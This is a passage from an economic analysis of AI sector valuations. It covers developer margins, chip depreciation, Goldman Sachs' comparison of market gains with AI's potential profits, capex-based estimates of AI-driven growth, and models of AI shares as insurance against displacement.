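PitchBook estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44% in the second quarter. At that level, a net margin of 30% would leave only 14% of revenue for research, sales, administration and tax, which seems too little for a company that has to keep training new models. The favourable case therefore needs a higher gross margin as well as higher sales.

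Competition could reduce developers' profits. Suppose a developer takes in $100 and spends $56 on serving its customers, leaving a gross profit of $44. If a rival forces it to cut prices by 20% and its costs stay the same, its gross profit falls to $24. The developer would have to sell 83% more to get back to $44. Falling computing costs may offset this, but rivals can pass the same savings on to customers.

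Gee reports that Anthropic cut the price of its Opus model by 67% in November 2025, and that companies can run freely available models themselves for 70 to 500 times less per unit of text. But he also argues that developers deliberately charge less than the most profitable price to win customers. If so, some of their losses are a choice, and margins could rise later. If developers did raise prices, investors would also learn how much of the current demand depends on low prices.

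How long a chip lasts affects profit because a developer or cloud company spreads the chip's cost over the years it expects to use it. The yearly charge is called depreciation. Suppose a company buys $100 billion of chips that bring in $40 billion a year after electricity and other running costs. If the chips last six years, depreciation is $16.7 billion a year and the company makes a yearly profit of $23.3 billion. If they last four years, the profit is $15 billion, and if they last three, it is $6.7 billion. A company that assumes six years when the chips will be obsolete after three reports large profits at first, then has to buy replacements much sooner than planned.

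OpenAI more often buys chips and servers directly, while Anthropic relies more on renting, according to EconoTimes. Renters still pay for depreciation, because the owner has to recover that cost through the rent. A long contract can also leave the renter paying for old chips.

Anthropic has promised to spend about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. The company will get computing power in return, and its expected margin already includes the cost, so subtracting the commitment from Anthropic's value like a debt would count the cost twice. The commitment does add risk, because the bills stay the same if sales disappoint. Cirrone and Chu (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills*, note that the big contracts can't be cancelled and that the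 money raised in the listing covers about the first year of computing costs. If a company expects $100 of revenue, $60 of fixed computing bills and $20 of other fixed costs, a 20% shortfall in revenue eliminates its $20 profit. Investors may reasonably require a higher return for that risk.

Anthropic had $131 billion on hand according to its October filing and has since raised $119.5 billion before expenses. OpenAI depends more on new investors. In financial forecasts that Gee cites, it expected to spend $121 billion on computing in 2028 and to lose $85 billion that year.

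Shares given to staff also dilute OpenAI's owners. They cost about 45% of its revenue in 2025, and Gee estimates the dilution at 6% to 8% a year. At 7%, someone who owns 1% of the company today would own only 0.76% after four years. The table includes this dilution only until 2030. After that, the net margin already accounts for staff shares, so including the dilution would count the same cost twice.

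### A model of scale, chip life and delay

*从故事到估值* (Tantu Macro, 2026), an August 2026 analysis on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, combines several of these inputs in one model. It treats the AI businesses of the hyperscalers and the main developers as a single company, which avoids double counting because the developers' payments to the cloud companies cancel out. The model still requires an estimate of how much of the hyperscalers' value comes from AI. Tantu Macro estimates the total market value of these AI businesses at $5.5 trillion.

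The combined company goes through three periods. It first builds its data centres. Then it waits for demand to take off, earning modest revenue and buying just enough chips to replace the old ones. Finally, revenue jumps to a much larger share of world output, and the company has to invest heavily again to serve the new demand. After the jump, revenue grows with the world economy. As with Nvidia, an analyst can start from today's market value and solve for the final share of world output it requires.

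Tantu Macro finds that AI's value could double if its revenue reached about 3% of world output, roughly the size of the electricity industry, and it were as profitable as software. At today's level of output, that revenue would be around $3.5 trillion a year. Almost no industry has been both that large and that profitable. If revenue fell well short of 3%, or if AI were only as profitable as a public utility, shareholders could lose much of the investment's value.

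The estimates change a great deal with the assumptions:

- Each additional percentage point of world output that AI earns as revenue adds $0.9 trillion to $4.0 trillion to its value today.
- Shortening the life of chips from four years to just over three removes about 70% of the value in the neutral scenario.
- Each year of delay before demand takes off removes $0.3 trillion to $0.8 trillion.

Chip life has such a large effect because the company must keep replacing its chips even after AI succeeds. If a quarter of its equipment wears out each year, revenue grows by 4% a year, and each dollar of equipment brings in a dollar of yearly revenue, the company has to invest 29% of its revenue. If a third wears out each year, it has to invest 37%, and the extra eight points are no longer available to shareholders. Delay hurts because the profits arrive later and the company has to keep replacing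 chips while it waits.

The model's sudden jump in revenue is unrealistic, and a gradual rise would bring in cash sooner and spread out the second round of investment. If the jump never comes, the model implies that AI revenue would need to stay at about 0.61% of world output, or over $700 billion a year, for the investment to break even. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $130 billion at their latest annualized rates. Even if the investment broke even, the businesses would be worth far less than their current market price.

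## The AI sector's total value against the profits AI could generate

Ten AI companies can each have a reasonable revenue forecast even if the ten forecasts can't all come true. To check for this, economists add up the rise in value of all AI-related companies and compare it with the present value of the extra profits AI could create in the whole economy. If the companies have gained much more than that, investors may expect more from AI than the economists do, expect these companies to take profits from others, or have paid too much.

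### The Goldman Sachs comparison

In November 2025, Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang of the investment bank Goldman Sachs compared the AI sector's total value with the profits AI could generate. *Goldman says the stock market has already priced in the AI boom* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports their finding that AI-related companies had gained over $19 trillion in value since ChatGPT's release three years earlier. The total included chipmakers, hyperscalers and almost $1 trillion for the three largest private AI developers.

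They compared the market gain with the bank's estimate of the capital revenue that AI would generate in the United States, meaning the part of the extra output that goes to owners of capital instead of workers. The bank put the present value of that revenue at $8 trillion in its baseline case, with a plausible range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion. The market gain was 2.4 times the baseline and at the top of the range. Even without the hyperscalers, chipmakers and private developers had gained more than $8 trillion, and those gains are hard to attribute to anything except AI.

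Fortune (2025) reported that the $8 trillion came from a note Joseph Briggs and colleagues at Goldman had published a month earlier, which argued that AI investment was not too high. The two conclusions are compatible because AI can earn back the money spent on data centres while people who overpaid for AI shares lose money.

### Rebuilding the $8 trillion

Goldman expects AI to raise US productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, which would leave output and company earnings about 15% higher. The total gain would be $20 trillion, of which $8 trillion, or 40%, would go to owners of capital as income, according to eWeek's *AI Boom Barely Begun, Goldman Sachs Says*. investingLive's *Goldman Sachs projects AI $8tn payoff* (2025) describes the $8 trillion as income over the next 10 to 15 years.

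A rough reconstruction also assumes that the US economy produces $30 trillion a year and would grow by 4% a year without AI, and that the discount rate is 9%. (Damodaran used the same growth and discount rates for Nvidia in late 2025.) In the first year, AI adds 1.5% to output, and owners of capital receive about $0.19 trillion of the gain. By the tenth year, AI adds 15% to a larger economy, and they receive $2.7 trillion. Their gains over the first ten years have a present value of $7.2 trillion. Including the eleventh year raises this to $8.2 trillion, close to Goldman's baseline.

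| Input | Starting value (total $8.2tn) | Lower value | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly productivity gain | 1.5 points | 1 point: $5.5tn | 3 points: $16.5tn |
| Capital's share of the gain | 40% | 30%: $6.2tn | 50%: $10.3tn |
| Years until the full effect | 10 | 5: $11.8tn | 15: $5.6tn |
| Discount rate | 9% | 7%: $9.4tn | 11%: $7.2tn |
| Years of gains counted | 11 | 10: $7.2tn | 15: $12.1tn; all future years: $30.6tn |

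investingLive attributes Goldman's wide range to adoption speed and productivity gains. In this reconstruction, the number of years counted matters even more. An analyst who counted all future capital income would get $30.6 trillion and might conclude that AI shares were cheap.

That would be a mistake, because capital income is much larger than profit. Companies use much of their capital income to replace old equipment and to pay taxes and interest. If shareholders keep a quarter of it, their share of the income from all future years is worth $7.7 trillion to them. So a figure near $8 trillion fits either eleven years of capital income or a permanent but much smaller stream of profit.

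Goldman also reasoned directly from profits. According to *Is the market overestimating AI?* (Zhao, 2025), company profits end up permanently 15% higher if AI does not permanently displace workers and the profit share of the economy stays stable. Share values should rise by less than 15% because the extra profits take years to arrive. With the discount and growth rates above, the rise is about 12%, or about $6 trillion for a stock market worth $50 trillion before AI.

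### Testing the gap

The gap has since widened. By July 2026, AI-related companies had gained about $27 trillion in value, while Goldman Sachs had raised its baseline to only about $9 trillion, according to its *Are US Stock Market Valuations Outpacing Fundamentals?* (2026).

Much of the $27 trillion is unrelated to AI. Amazon's retail business and Microsoft's office software have grown too, and share prices tend to rise over time. A group of companies worth $12 trillion in November 2022 would have gained $3.1 trillion in three years at an ordinary 8% a year. November 2022 also came near the end of a bad year for technology shares, so part of the later rise was a recovery. Adding up market values also counts some of the gain twice, since Google's share price already reflects the Anthropic shares that Google owns.

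*高盛再谈AI热潮现状* (Zhao, 2026) describes narrower measures that Goldman tried. The companies most purely focused on AI had gained about $14 trillion, and adding a quarter of the other companies' gains brought the total to $17 trillion. The choice of a quarter is a judgment, but even $14 trillion is more than 50% above the baseline.

The baseline may also be too low. According to investingLive's *Goldman see AI investment sustainable* (2025), it leaves out profits earned across borders, new sources of profit and any breakthrough towards human-level AI. In the optimistic case Zhao describes, US companies collect half of the world's AI revenue, the capital share is higher, adoption is faster and the discount rate is lower. In the reconstruction, a capital share of 50%, full adoption in five years and a 7% discount rate together give $16.7 trillion, before any foreign revenue. That is enough to explain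 the $17 trillion measure, but it requires all three favourable changes.

A larger productivity effect could also close the gap between $9 trillion and $27 trillion. AI would have to raise annual productivity growth by 4.5 percentage points for ten years, three times Goldman's assumption. But in Cochrane's basic model, with a risk-aversion coefficient of two, three extra points of growth also raise the discount rate by six points. In the reconstruction, a 4.5-point gain is worth $24.7 trillion at a 9% discount rate but only $17.0 trillion at 15%.

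The baseline covers profits in the whole economy, including those of banks, retailers and manufacturers that use AI. If these users kept half of the extra profits, AI companies would get only $4.5 trillion of the $9 trillion, and the gap would double. So far there is little sign of such profits. According to *When will AI start boosting corporate earnings?*, only 2% of the large US companies in the S&P 500 put a number on AI's effect on their earnings in second-quarter earnings calls.

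But AI companies can gain value without creating new profit, by taking existing profit from older businesses. Goldman Sachs' *Will the Corporate Investment in AI Pay Off?* (2026) lists advertising, software, cybersecurity and transport as industries where this seems likely. The $27 trillion includes the gains of the AI companies but not the losses of the companies they displace. A complete test would subtract those losses, and I think leaving them out is the most serious weakness in the comparison.

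### One dollar, three revenues

The same customer payment appears in the revenue of several AI companies. Suppose a business pays an AI developer $1 a year. If the developer's gross margin is 44%, as PitchBook estimated for Anthropic, it spends 56 cents on serving the customer. Assume all of this goes to a cloud company, which has to buy 30 cents' worth of chips a year to provide the service. The rest of the 56 cents covers electricity, buildings and the cloud company's profit. The developer, the cloud company and the chipmaker together report $1.86 of revenue from the customer's $1.

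Timing makes the first year look even better. If chips last four years, the cloud company has to buy $1.20 worth of them up front.

| | Revenue in year 1 | Revenue in each of years 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Cloud company | $0.56 | $0.56 |
| Chipmaker | $1.20 | $0 |
| Total reported | $2.76 | $1.56 |
| Paid by the final customer | $1.00 | $1.00 |

The chipmaker has its best year first, then sells nothing more until demand grows or the chips wear out. Record chip profits can therefore coexist with losses among the chipmakers' customers. In May 2026 James Covello, Goldman's head of global equity research, called this pattern unsustainable because chip companies are supposed to do well when their customers do.

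Each company subtracts what it pays the next, so adding up their profits does not count the customer's dollar twice. Investors can still expect too much profit in total. Suppose they expect net margins of 30% at the developer (the favourable margin in the earlier table), 25% at the cloud company (the margin assumed for cloud companies) and 56% at the chipmaker (Nvidia's latest margin). Profits would then total 61 cents of the customer's dollar, leaving 39 cents for staff, electricity, buildings, manufacturing and tax along the chain.

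Wilson and Chang call this the fallacy of aggregation. It also affects direct competitors. If four companies will share $100 billion of yearly profit and buyers pay 20 times profit, the four are worth $2 trillion together. But if each company's investors expect it to win 40% of that profit, they will value the four at $3.2 trillion.

### When early profits fade

Wilson and Chang also warn of a fallacy of extrapolation, in which investors treat a temporary rise in profits as permanent. Suppose a company earns $100 billion a year, but $40 billion of that comes from a shortage that competitors will gradually end. Investors value the company at 20 times profit, or $2 trillion. If the extra $40 billion shrinks by $8 billion a year until it is gone, those temporary profits are worth only about $99 billion at a 9% discount rate. The lasting $60 billion a year is worth $1.2 trillion at 20 times profit,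 so the whole company is worth about $1.3 trillion. Its price is 54% too high, even though it looks ordinary relative to current earnings.

Goldman's strategists see this as the main danger for technology shares. The five largest US companies now trade at only slightly higher multiples than the rest of the S&P 500, but the strategists wrote that there "may be an earnings bubble", according to Investing.com (*Goldman*, 2026). Profit growth is also very concentrated. Goldman expected Nvidia and the memory-chip maker Micron to supply about 40% of the S&P 500's profit growth in the second quarter of 2026, according to NeoFeed.

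These profits depend on investment that is still rising. Goldman forecasts global AI investment of $1.1 trillion in 2026 and $1.8 trillion in 2027 (EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027*, 2026). But it expects S&P 500 earnings growth to slow from 36% to 11% as the momentum of that investment peaks (Free Press Journal's *Goldman Sachs Flags Sharp Slowdown In US Corporate Profits*, 2026). A chipmaker's sales can stop growing if its customers stop increasing their investment, even if they keep investing heavily.

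Even if AI produces all the profits in Goldman's baseline, today's shareholders may not receive them. In the railway and telecommunications booms, some of the best returns went to later investors who bought the infrastructure cheaply, according to Oninvest's *Goldman Sachs*.

### How much of the price depends on growth

Another measure, the present value of growth opportunities (PVGO), doesn't require a forecast of AI's effects. It is the price of shares minus what they would be worth if current earnings continued forever without growing. This difference is what investors pay for profitable investments that companies have yet to make.

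*Opportunities and Expectations* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026), a Morgan Stanley paper, assumes a cost of equity (the discount rate for shares) of 8.75%. At that rate, earnings of $1 a year forever are worth 1 / 0.0875, or about $11.40. In June 2026 the S&P 500 traded at 21.9 times expected earnings for the year. Earnings held at that level therefore accounted for 52% of the price, and the present value of growth opportunities (PVGO) made up the other 48%.

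*The Simple Test To See Through AI Stock Hype* (Joseph, 2026) puts the share in the mid-50s at the end of 2025, compared with an average of 35% since 1961. That estimate uses earnings from the previous four quarters instead of forecast earnings, so the lower figure of 48% in June does not show that hopes for growth had faded.

The June figure also depends on the discount rate, and could be anywhere from 40% to 54% with the 7.6% to 9.9% range from Damodaran's estimates. It depends even more on the definition of "no growth". Earnings that stay flat in dollars lose value to inflation every year. If earnings kept up with inflation of 2.5%, the future earnings would be worth 16 times current annual earnings, and PVGO would fall to 27%.

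High PVGO has tended to come before lower returns. The S&P 500 returned 11.6% a year over the decade after years in the lowest quarter for PVGO, against 7.6% after years in the highest quarter. Microsoft's shares, for example, recovered strongly after 2012, when its PVGO was −53%, meaning that investors expected its profits to shrink. But the correlation for the index is only −0.26, and some companies have been exceptions. Amazon's PVGO was above 100% in the late 1990s because the company was losing money, yet its share price grew rapidly over the long run.

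PVGO covers every kind of growth, so a high PVGO for the whole market can't be attributed to AI alone. For AI companies it can also be misleadingly low, because a boom in current profits makes the price look well supported. Nvidia is priced at 13 times its current profit, so its PVGO is only 12% of the price using Morgan Stanley's cost of equity. If half of that profit is temporary, the lasting half supports 44% of the price, and the other 56% depends on the boom continuing or on future growth.

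## What AI investment and market valuations together imply about growth

Nvidia's profits depend on how much its customers keep spending on data centres. The amount they spend is also evidence of how productive they expect AI to be, because a company that tries to maximise its value builds a data centre only if it expects the income to cover the cost. Economists call this inference revealed preference. It concerns the beliefs of managers rather than those of investors, which share prices reflect.

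*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) applies the idea to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The five companies' combined capital expenditure (capex) was flat at about $150 billion in 2022 and 2023, then rose sharply.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of the five companies | $155bn | $226bn | $381bn | $755bn | $1,090bn |
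| Relative to US output | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of US output in the late 1990s. The comparison is rough because the five companies also build abroad.

The 2026 forecast comes mostly from the companies' own guidance, but the 2027 figure is Wachter and Wachter's estimate. Both now look slightly low. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that by late October the four companies other than Oracle expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, compared with $690 billion in Wachter and Wachter's paper. For 2027, Goldman Sachs forecasts $1.2 trillion for five hyperscalers and the analysts' consensus is $1.1 trillion, according to 东方财富网's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026). Such forecasts can be far off. In late 2025 the consensus for 2026 was only $527 billion, according to Goldman Sachs.

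### Why a boom triggers building

The model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Each sector's output follows a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula for combining inputs:

Output = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

K is capital, which for AI means data centres and chips, and z is productivity. Doubling both doubles output, but doubling only capital raises it by 26%, because each extra data centre adds less than the one before.

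Companies keep investing until the last dollar of capital earns just enough to cover its yearly cost, which is the required return plus depreciation. Wachter and Wachter assume a required return of 15% and depreciation of 25%, so the last dollar must earn 40 cents a year.

Once in a while, a boom multiplies productivity in the AI sector. Earlier models of rare events mostly studied disasters and assumed that a disaster destroys capital and productivity in the same proportion. The surviving capital then earns as much per dollar as before, so companies have no reason to change their investment. An AI boom, by contrast, raises productivity without creating any data centres. If productivity rises by a factor of 2.69, an extra dollar of capital earns 77 cents a year instead of 40. Companies then rush to build until they have 2.69 times as much capital and an extra dollar earns 40 cents again.

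The amount of capital that companies want therefore grows by the same factor as productivity:

Capital wanted after the boom / capital wanted before = size of the boom

The required return affects both amounts equally and cancels out, but only if it stays the same throughout. It does not cancel out in a reverse DCF of a share price.

### How large a boom

Wachter and Wachter treat 2022 as a normal year, in which the five companies spent $155 billion only to replace worn-out capital. If a quarter of capital wears out each year, their capital stock was $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027, the companies spend $2.45 trillion in total. The model assumes that all the expansion happens in the first year and that companies replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three. A boom of 2.69, which raises the capital stock to 2.69 times its original size, matches this total, with $155 billion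 to replace old capital, $1.05 trillion for expansion and $1.25 trillion for later replacement.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Size of the boom |
|---|---|
| Wachter and Wachter's starting case | 2.7 |
| Capex of $795bn in 2026 and $1.2tn in 2027 | 2.8 |
| No growth in capex in 2027 | 2.4 |
| 15% of capital wears out each year | 2.2 |
| 33% of capital wears out each year | 3.0 |
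| Required return falls from 15% to 10% | 2.2 |
| Expansion happens when the money is spent, not all in 2024 | 3.5 |
| Half of the 2022 spending had nothing to do with AI | 4.4 |

The uncertain 2027 figure matters surprisingly little. Cheaper capital can't explain the spending either, because without any boom the required return would have to fall to about −4%, meaning companies would accept losing money.

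The larger boom in the last row hardly changes the estimate of growth. If only half of the 2022 spending was for AI, the AI sector started at half the size, so a boom of 4.4 adds the same output as a boom of 2.7 in the starting case. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment* (2026), Jessica Wachter makes the related point that the 2.7 applies to AI capital, not to the whole economy.

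Zhao's *高盛测算* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs calculated a similar requirement using ordinary accounting. To earn 15% on the $1.73 trillion that six companies will spend in 2026 and 2027, they would need about $164 billion of yearly operating profit from 2028 to 2030, plus $276 billion a year to cover depreciation, for a total of $440 billion a year. In slides on their paper, Wachter and Wachter estimate about the same amount of extra yearly income from AI capital after a single boom. The match is partly coincidence, because Goldman covers fewer years and assumes equipment lasts longer.

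Goldman's target requires about $470 billion of revenue a year. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already have $1.69 trillion of cloud contracts, but much of that total comes from a few AI developers that depend on new investment to pay their bills.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The AI sector starts at 3.1% of output, so multiplying it by 2.69 adds about 5% to the economy. The paper's larger numbers come from further booms of the same size. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of one in 2029 and again in 2030.

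| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | Extra output | AI's share of output | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5.4% | 8% | $441bn |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.7% | 19% | $1,186bn |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58.2% | 39% | $3,192bn |

The 50% chance is an assumption, not an estimate from the spending data. It was chosen because it is the most uncertain probability possible. It also had to be limited to two years, because a permanent 50% chance would mean expected growth of about 85% a year and make AI companies infinitely valuable.

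The three scenarios average 26% extra output. That average falls to 8.5% if the chance of a boom each year is 10% instead of 50%. So the investment data support only the first 5%, or about 0.8 percentage points of growth a year. Jessica Wachter compares this to the information technology boom of the 1990s.

Longer-range forecasts of capex are higher than in the moderate scenario, where investment falls by more than half after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows that analysts expect $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion every year from 2027 to 2030. If a quarter of the capital wears out each year, companies would have about $3.6 trillion of it at the end of 2030, twice what they want in the moderate scenario and three quarters of what they want in the transformative one. Spending that much would make sense only if companies expected AI to improve much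 further. But these are analysts' forecasts, and companies can still cut back.

The paper's abstract gives 58 points of extra growth by 2030 in the singularity scenario, while its introduction gives about 40. Timing probably explains the difference. In the model, companies can close only a third of the gap between actual and desired capital each year. At that speed, extra output is roughly 40% in 2030 and reaches 58% some years later, once companies have built the data centres they want. If that is the explanation, 40 is the better figure for 2030.

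### What share prices add

Wachter and Wachter use share prices only to set the long-run probability of further booms after 2030. In May 2026 the S&P 500 had a dividend yield of 1.06%. They add an assumed equity risk premium of 5% to the 2.7% yield on inflation-protected government bonds, which gives a required return of about 8% after inflation. The constant-growth formula subtracts the dividend yield from that return, which implies that dividends grow by about 7% a year. Each boom adds 169% to AI output, so a 4% chance of a boom every year produces average growth of 7%.

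This is much weaker evidence than the capex, because the result depends on the assumed premium. Across Damodaran's range of 3.59% to 5.83%, the probability varies from 3.1% to 4.4%. The calculation also attributes all dividend growth to AI, although Wachter and Wachter assume elsewhere that the economy would grow by 2.5% a year without it. And it leaves out the cash companies return through share buybacks. If buybacks are as large as dividends, and 2.5 percentage points of the growth would occur without AI, the probability falls to about 2%.

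With a 4% chance of a boom each year, 44% of the simulated paths from 2030 to 2050 contain no booms. The average across all paths still grows quickly because a few paths contain several.

### Interest rates and the equity premium

According to the abstract, the safe interest rate rises by about half a percentage point and the equity premium by about three points, both assuming a risk-aversion coefficient of three. Higher expected growth raises the safe rate only a little, because no boom comes in 96% of years and cautious people keep saving for those years. Bond yields could therefore stay fairly low even if investors expected high average growth, as long as they expected it to come in rare jumps.

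The equity premium rises because shares pay off most after a boom, when people are already rich. *Hedging the Singularity* assumes the reverse. But the three-point rise applies only in a distant future where AI makes up the whole economy. With AI at its moderate share of output, the premium rises by only 0.03 points, and even in the singularity scenario it rises by only 0.6 points. The model also puts the premium without AI at 0.4%, far below the 5% that Wachter and Wachter use to interpret share prices. This gap is the equity premium puzzle, and it makes the model a poor guide to how much the premium would change.

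### Reasons to build without a boom

The argument assumes that companies invest rationally, as Jessica Wachter agreed when a listener raised the point. But managers may be too optimistic. Telecommunications companies, for example, laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than their customers then needed. If managers are too optimistic about AI, the 2.7 accurately measures what they believe but is an upper bound on the true gain.

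The fallacy of aggregation can also lead to overbuilding, even when managers are right about the technology. Suppose five equal companies share a market that will never grow, and each expects its share to rise from 20% to 54%. Each will want 2.7 times as much capital, and an economist using this method would infer a boom of 2.7 where there is none. Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating the calculation for each company separately, and get booms ranging from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. This doesn't really answer the objection, because the calculation will also give a large boom for a company that plans to take its rivals' customers.

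Some AI spending may protect existing profit rather than add to it. If AI threatens to cut a search engine's yearly profit from $100 billion to $60 billion, its owner can rationally spend up to $40 billion a year to prevent this. Alphabet may be in this position. Its search revenue grew by 12% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 17% in the second, and its shares fell almost 13% after the results, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

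The fall also shows that shareholders can be less enthusiastic than the managers who spend their money, although Alphabet's disappointing earnings were probably part of the reason. Fitzgerald calculated that the four largest spenders had only $62 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after investment) over the past year, down 70% from the year before. Contracts already fix much of their future spending. They and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to data centres, leases and energy (Stanciuc 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*), so capex in 2027 will partly reflect what managers believed when they signed.

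However, Wachter and Wachter also assume that competition drives the profit on the last data centre down to the required return. If companies instead build less to keep prices high, the boom they expect must be larger than 2.7.

High share prices may cause some of the investment, in which case the two are not independent evidence about growth. *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) models an economy in which overly optimistic valuations lead companies to build AI capital that remains after share prices fall. The new capital shifts income towards owners who save a lot, which lowers interest rates and can keep investment high. So the investment could raise growth permanently even if the optimism was mistaken.

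### The gap with task-based estimates

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. In Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, AI adds nearly eight times as much to output in seven years.

Part of the gap comes from measuring different things. Output in the model grows partly because companies build more data centres, and total factor productivity excludes growth from that source. Before companies build any more, the boom raises AI output by 93%, which is about 2.9% of the whole economy's output. The 2.9% is the fairer figure to compare with Acemoglu's, and it is about four times as large.

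The rest comes from the evidence each method uses. A task-based estimate multiplies the share of work that AI can do profitably by the cost saved. If AI can take over 5% of all work and make it 14% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.7%. This approach can miss new products and later improvements in AI, whereas investment reflects what managers hope for, including things that may never happen.

Wachter and Wachter also hold the output of all other industries fixed. This ignores the sales that other businesses lose to AI, which makes their estimate too high, and the productivity that businesses gain by using it, which makes the estimate too low. If half of the AI sector's extra output replaced sales elsewhere, the 2.9% would shrink to about 1.5%.

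Surveys suggest that Acemoglu's figure is already too low. In 2026, workers reported that AI had raised their productivity by 2.2% in total, up from 1.6% a year earlier, according to 龙 in *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*. But workers are poor judges of their own productivity, and only 12.6% used AI every day. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the boom does not yet appear in productivity data.

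## Why AI shares can be expensive without high expected profits

An analyst who infers revenue from a share price has to assume a required return, and usually picks one that would suit any risky company. Investors may accept a lower return from AI shares because the shares help protect them against losses AI might cause them. They may also pay for a small chance of enormous growth, or hope to sell to someone more optimistic. In each case, the price can be high even if investors think modest profits are most likely.

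### Shares as insurance against AI

An accountant who might lose work to AI has a reason to own AI shares even at a poor expected return, because the shares would gain value when the accountant's income fell. Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, models this motive in *Hedging the Singularity*. AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline. Chen warns that one proposition, about when households would want to block AI development, is wrong as written. The share prices still follow from the model's equations.

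In the model, a typical household sets share prices. Each year there is a small chance of a singularity, defined as a sudden jump in AI productivity. If one occurs, total consumption rises by 50%, but the household's share halves, so the household consumes 25% less. Owners of private AI companies get the rest. With a risk-aversion coefficient of four, an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to the household after a singularity. AI shares pay 15% of all dividends before a singularity and 32% after. Because the economy also grows, AI dividends more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by only 20%.

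Leaving out the risk of extinction, the price of a share relative to its yearly dividend is approximately

Price / dividend = A / (1 − A), where A = 0.905 × [(1 − p) + p × v × G]

Here p is the yearly chance of a singularity, v is the value of an extra dollar after a singularity relative to before it, and G is the factor by which the share's dividend jumps. The 0.905 reflects the household's impatience and the economy's ordinary growth. With a 1% yearly chance of a singularity, the formula gives a ratio of 13.3 for other shares. For AI shares it gives 76, far above the exact solution of 26.5, because the formula assumes that their dividends could triple again in every later singularity.

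The next table keeps the 1% chance and all the dividends fixed, and changes only what a singularity does to the household.

| Household consumption after a singularity | Price/dividend, AI shares | Price/dividend, other shares |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 25% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| Stays the same | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| Rises 50%, like the economy | 9.1 | 8.8 |

AI shares cost almost three times as much in the top row as in the bottom row, although investors expect the same dividends in both. In the top row, investors accept an expected return of 7.3% a year on AI shares, compared with 9.9% on other shares.

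The bottom row shows roughly what would happen if the household could invest in every AI company. Chen's result therefore depends on incomplete markets, meaning that people can't buy or insure everything that affects them. Households can't buy a share of all the gains from AI because founders keep large stakes and some of the companies that will profit don't exist yet.

The underlying idea, displacement risk, comes from *The Demographics of Innovation and Asset Returns* (Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, 2009). Innovation raises total output but takes profits from existing companies and makes older workers' skills less valuable. Much of the gain goes to future inventors, whose companies investors can't buy yet. Growth companies get more of their value from future inventions, so they offer some protection against this risk, and investors accept a lower return from them. But existing companies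 as a group lose from innovation, which raises the return investors require from the stock market as a whole. Displacement risk can therefore make AI shares expensive compared with other shares while making shares in general cheaper.

*Left Behind* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman, 2018) shows that the return investors want from technology shares depends on the type of technology. When progress comes through new equipment, old equipment loses value, and investors will pay for protection against that loss. Progress that makes all equipment more productive benefits most shareholders, so investors want extra return for holding shares that depend on it. AI could do either, since it competes with some older businesses and makes others more efficient. The paper finds some support for displacement in data on past patents. When new patents were worth more, judging by share-price reactions, the market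 as a whole tended to do worse, growth companies did better than cheaper companies, and inequality rose.

There are reasons to doubt that insurance explains much of today's AI share prices. The people with the most to lose from automation own few shares. Kogan and colleagues cite an estimate that the top fifth of households by assets hold more than 98% of all stocks. These households depend less on wages, though they may still fear for their businesses or their other shares. Listings such as Anthropic's also let ordinary investors buy shares in AI companies that were private, so they should have less reason to buy other AI shares as a substitute.

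The model is also very sensitive to its assumptions. If a singularity multiplied the economy by ten and left the household with a twentieth of its former share, the model's price for AI shares would be infinite. Taxes that passed some of the gains to households would make AI shares less valuable as insurance.

Returns so far don't fit the insurance account well, because insurance should earn less than other investments. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) found in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* that the shares most closely linked to AI use beat the least closely linked by about 0.6% a week between January 2024 and April 2026. That gap is over 30% a year, so it probably reflects good surprises more than the return investors required. Demand for insurance could even have contributed to the gap, because shares that serve as insurance rise in price when more investors decide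 they need it.

In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) tested shares' sensitivity to news about AI's social and environmental harms, including job losses. Shen found no reliable difference in returns between more and less sensitive shares, but the category also covers energy use and data centres, which could hide an effect of job losses alone.

### Uncertain growth

Suppose a share will pay $4 next year and investors require a 10% return. If they are sure the payout will grow by 5% a year forever, the share is worth $80. Now suppose they think growth is equally likely to be 2% or 8%. The share is worth $50 in the first case and $200 in the second, or $125 on average. Expected growth is still 5%, but the price is 56% higher, because fast growth adds more value than slow growth removes.

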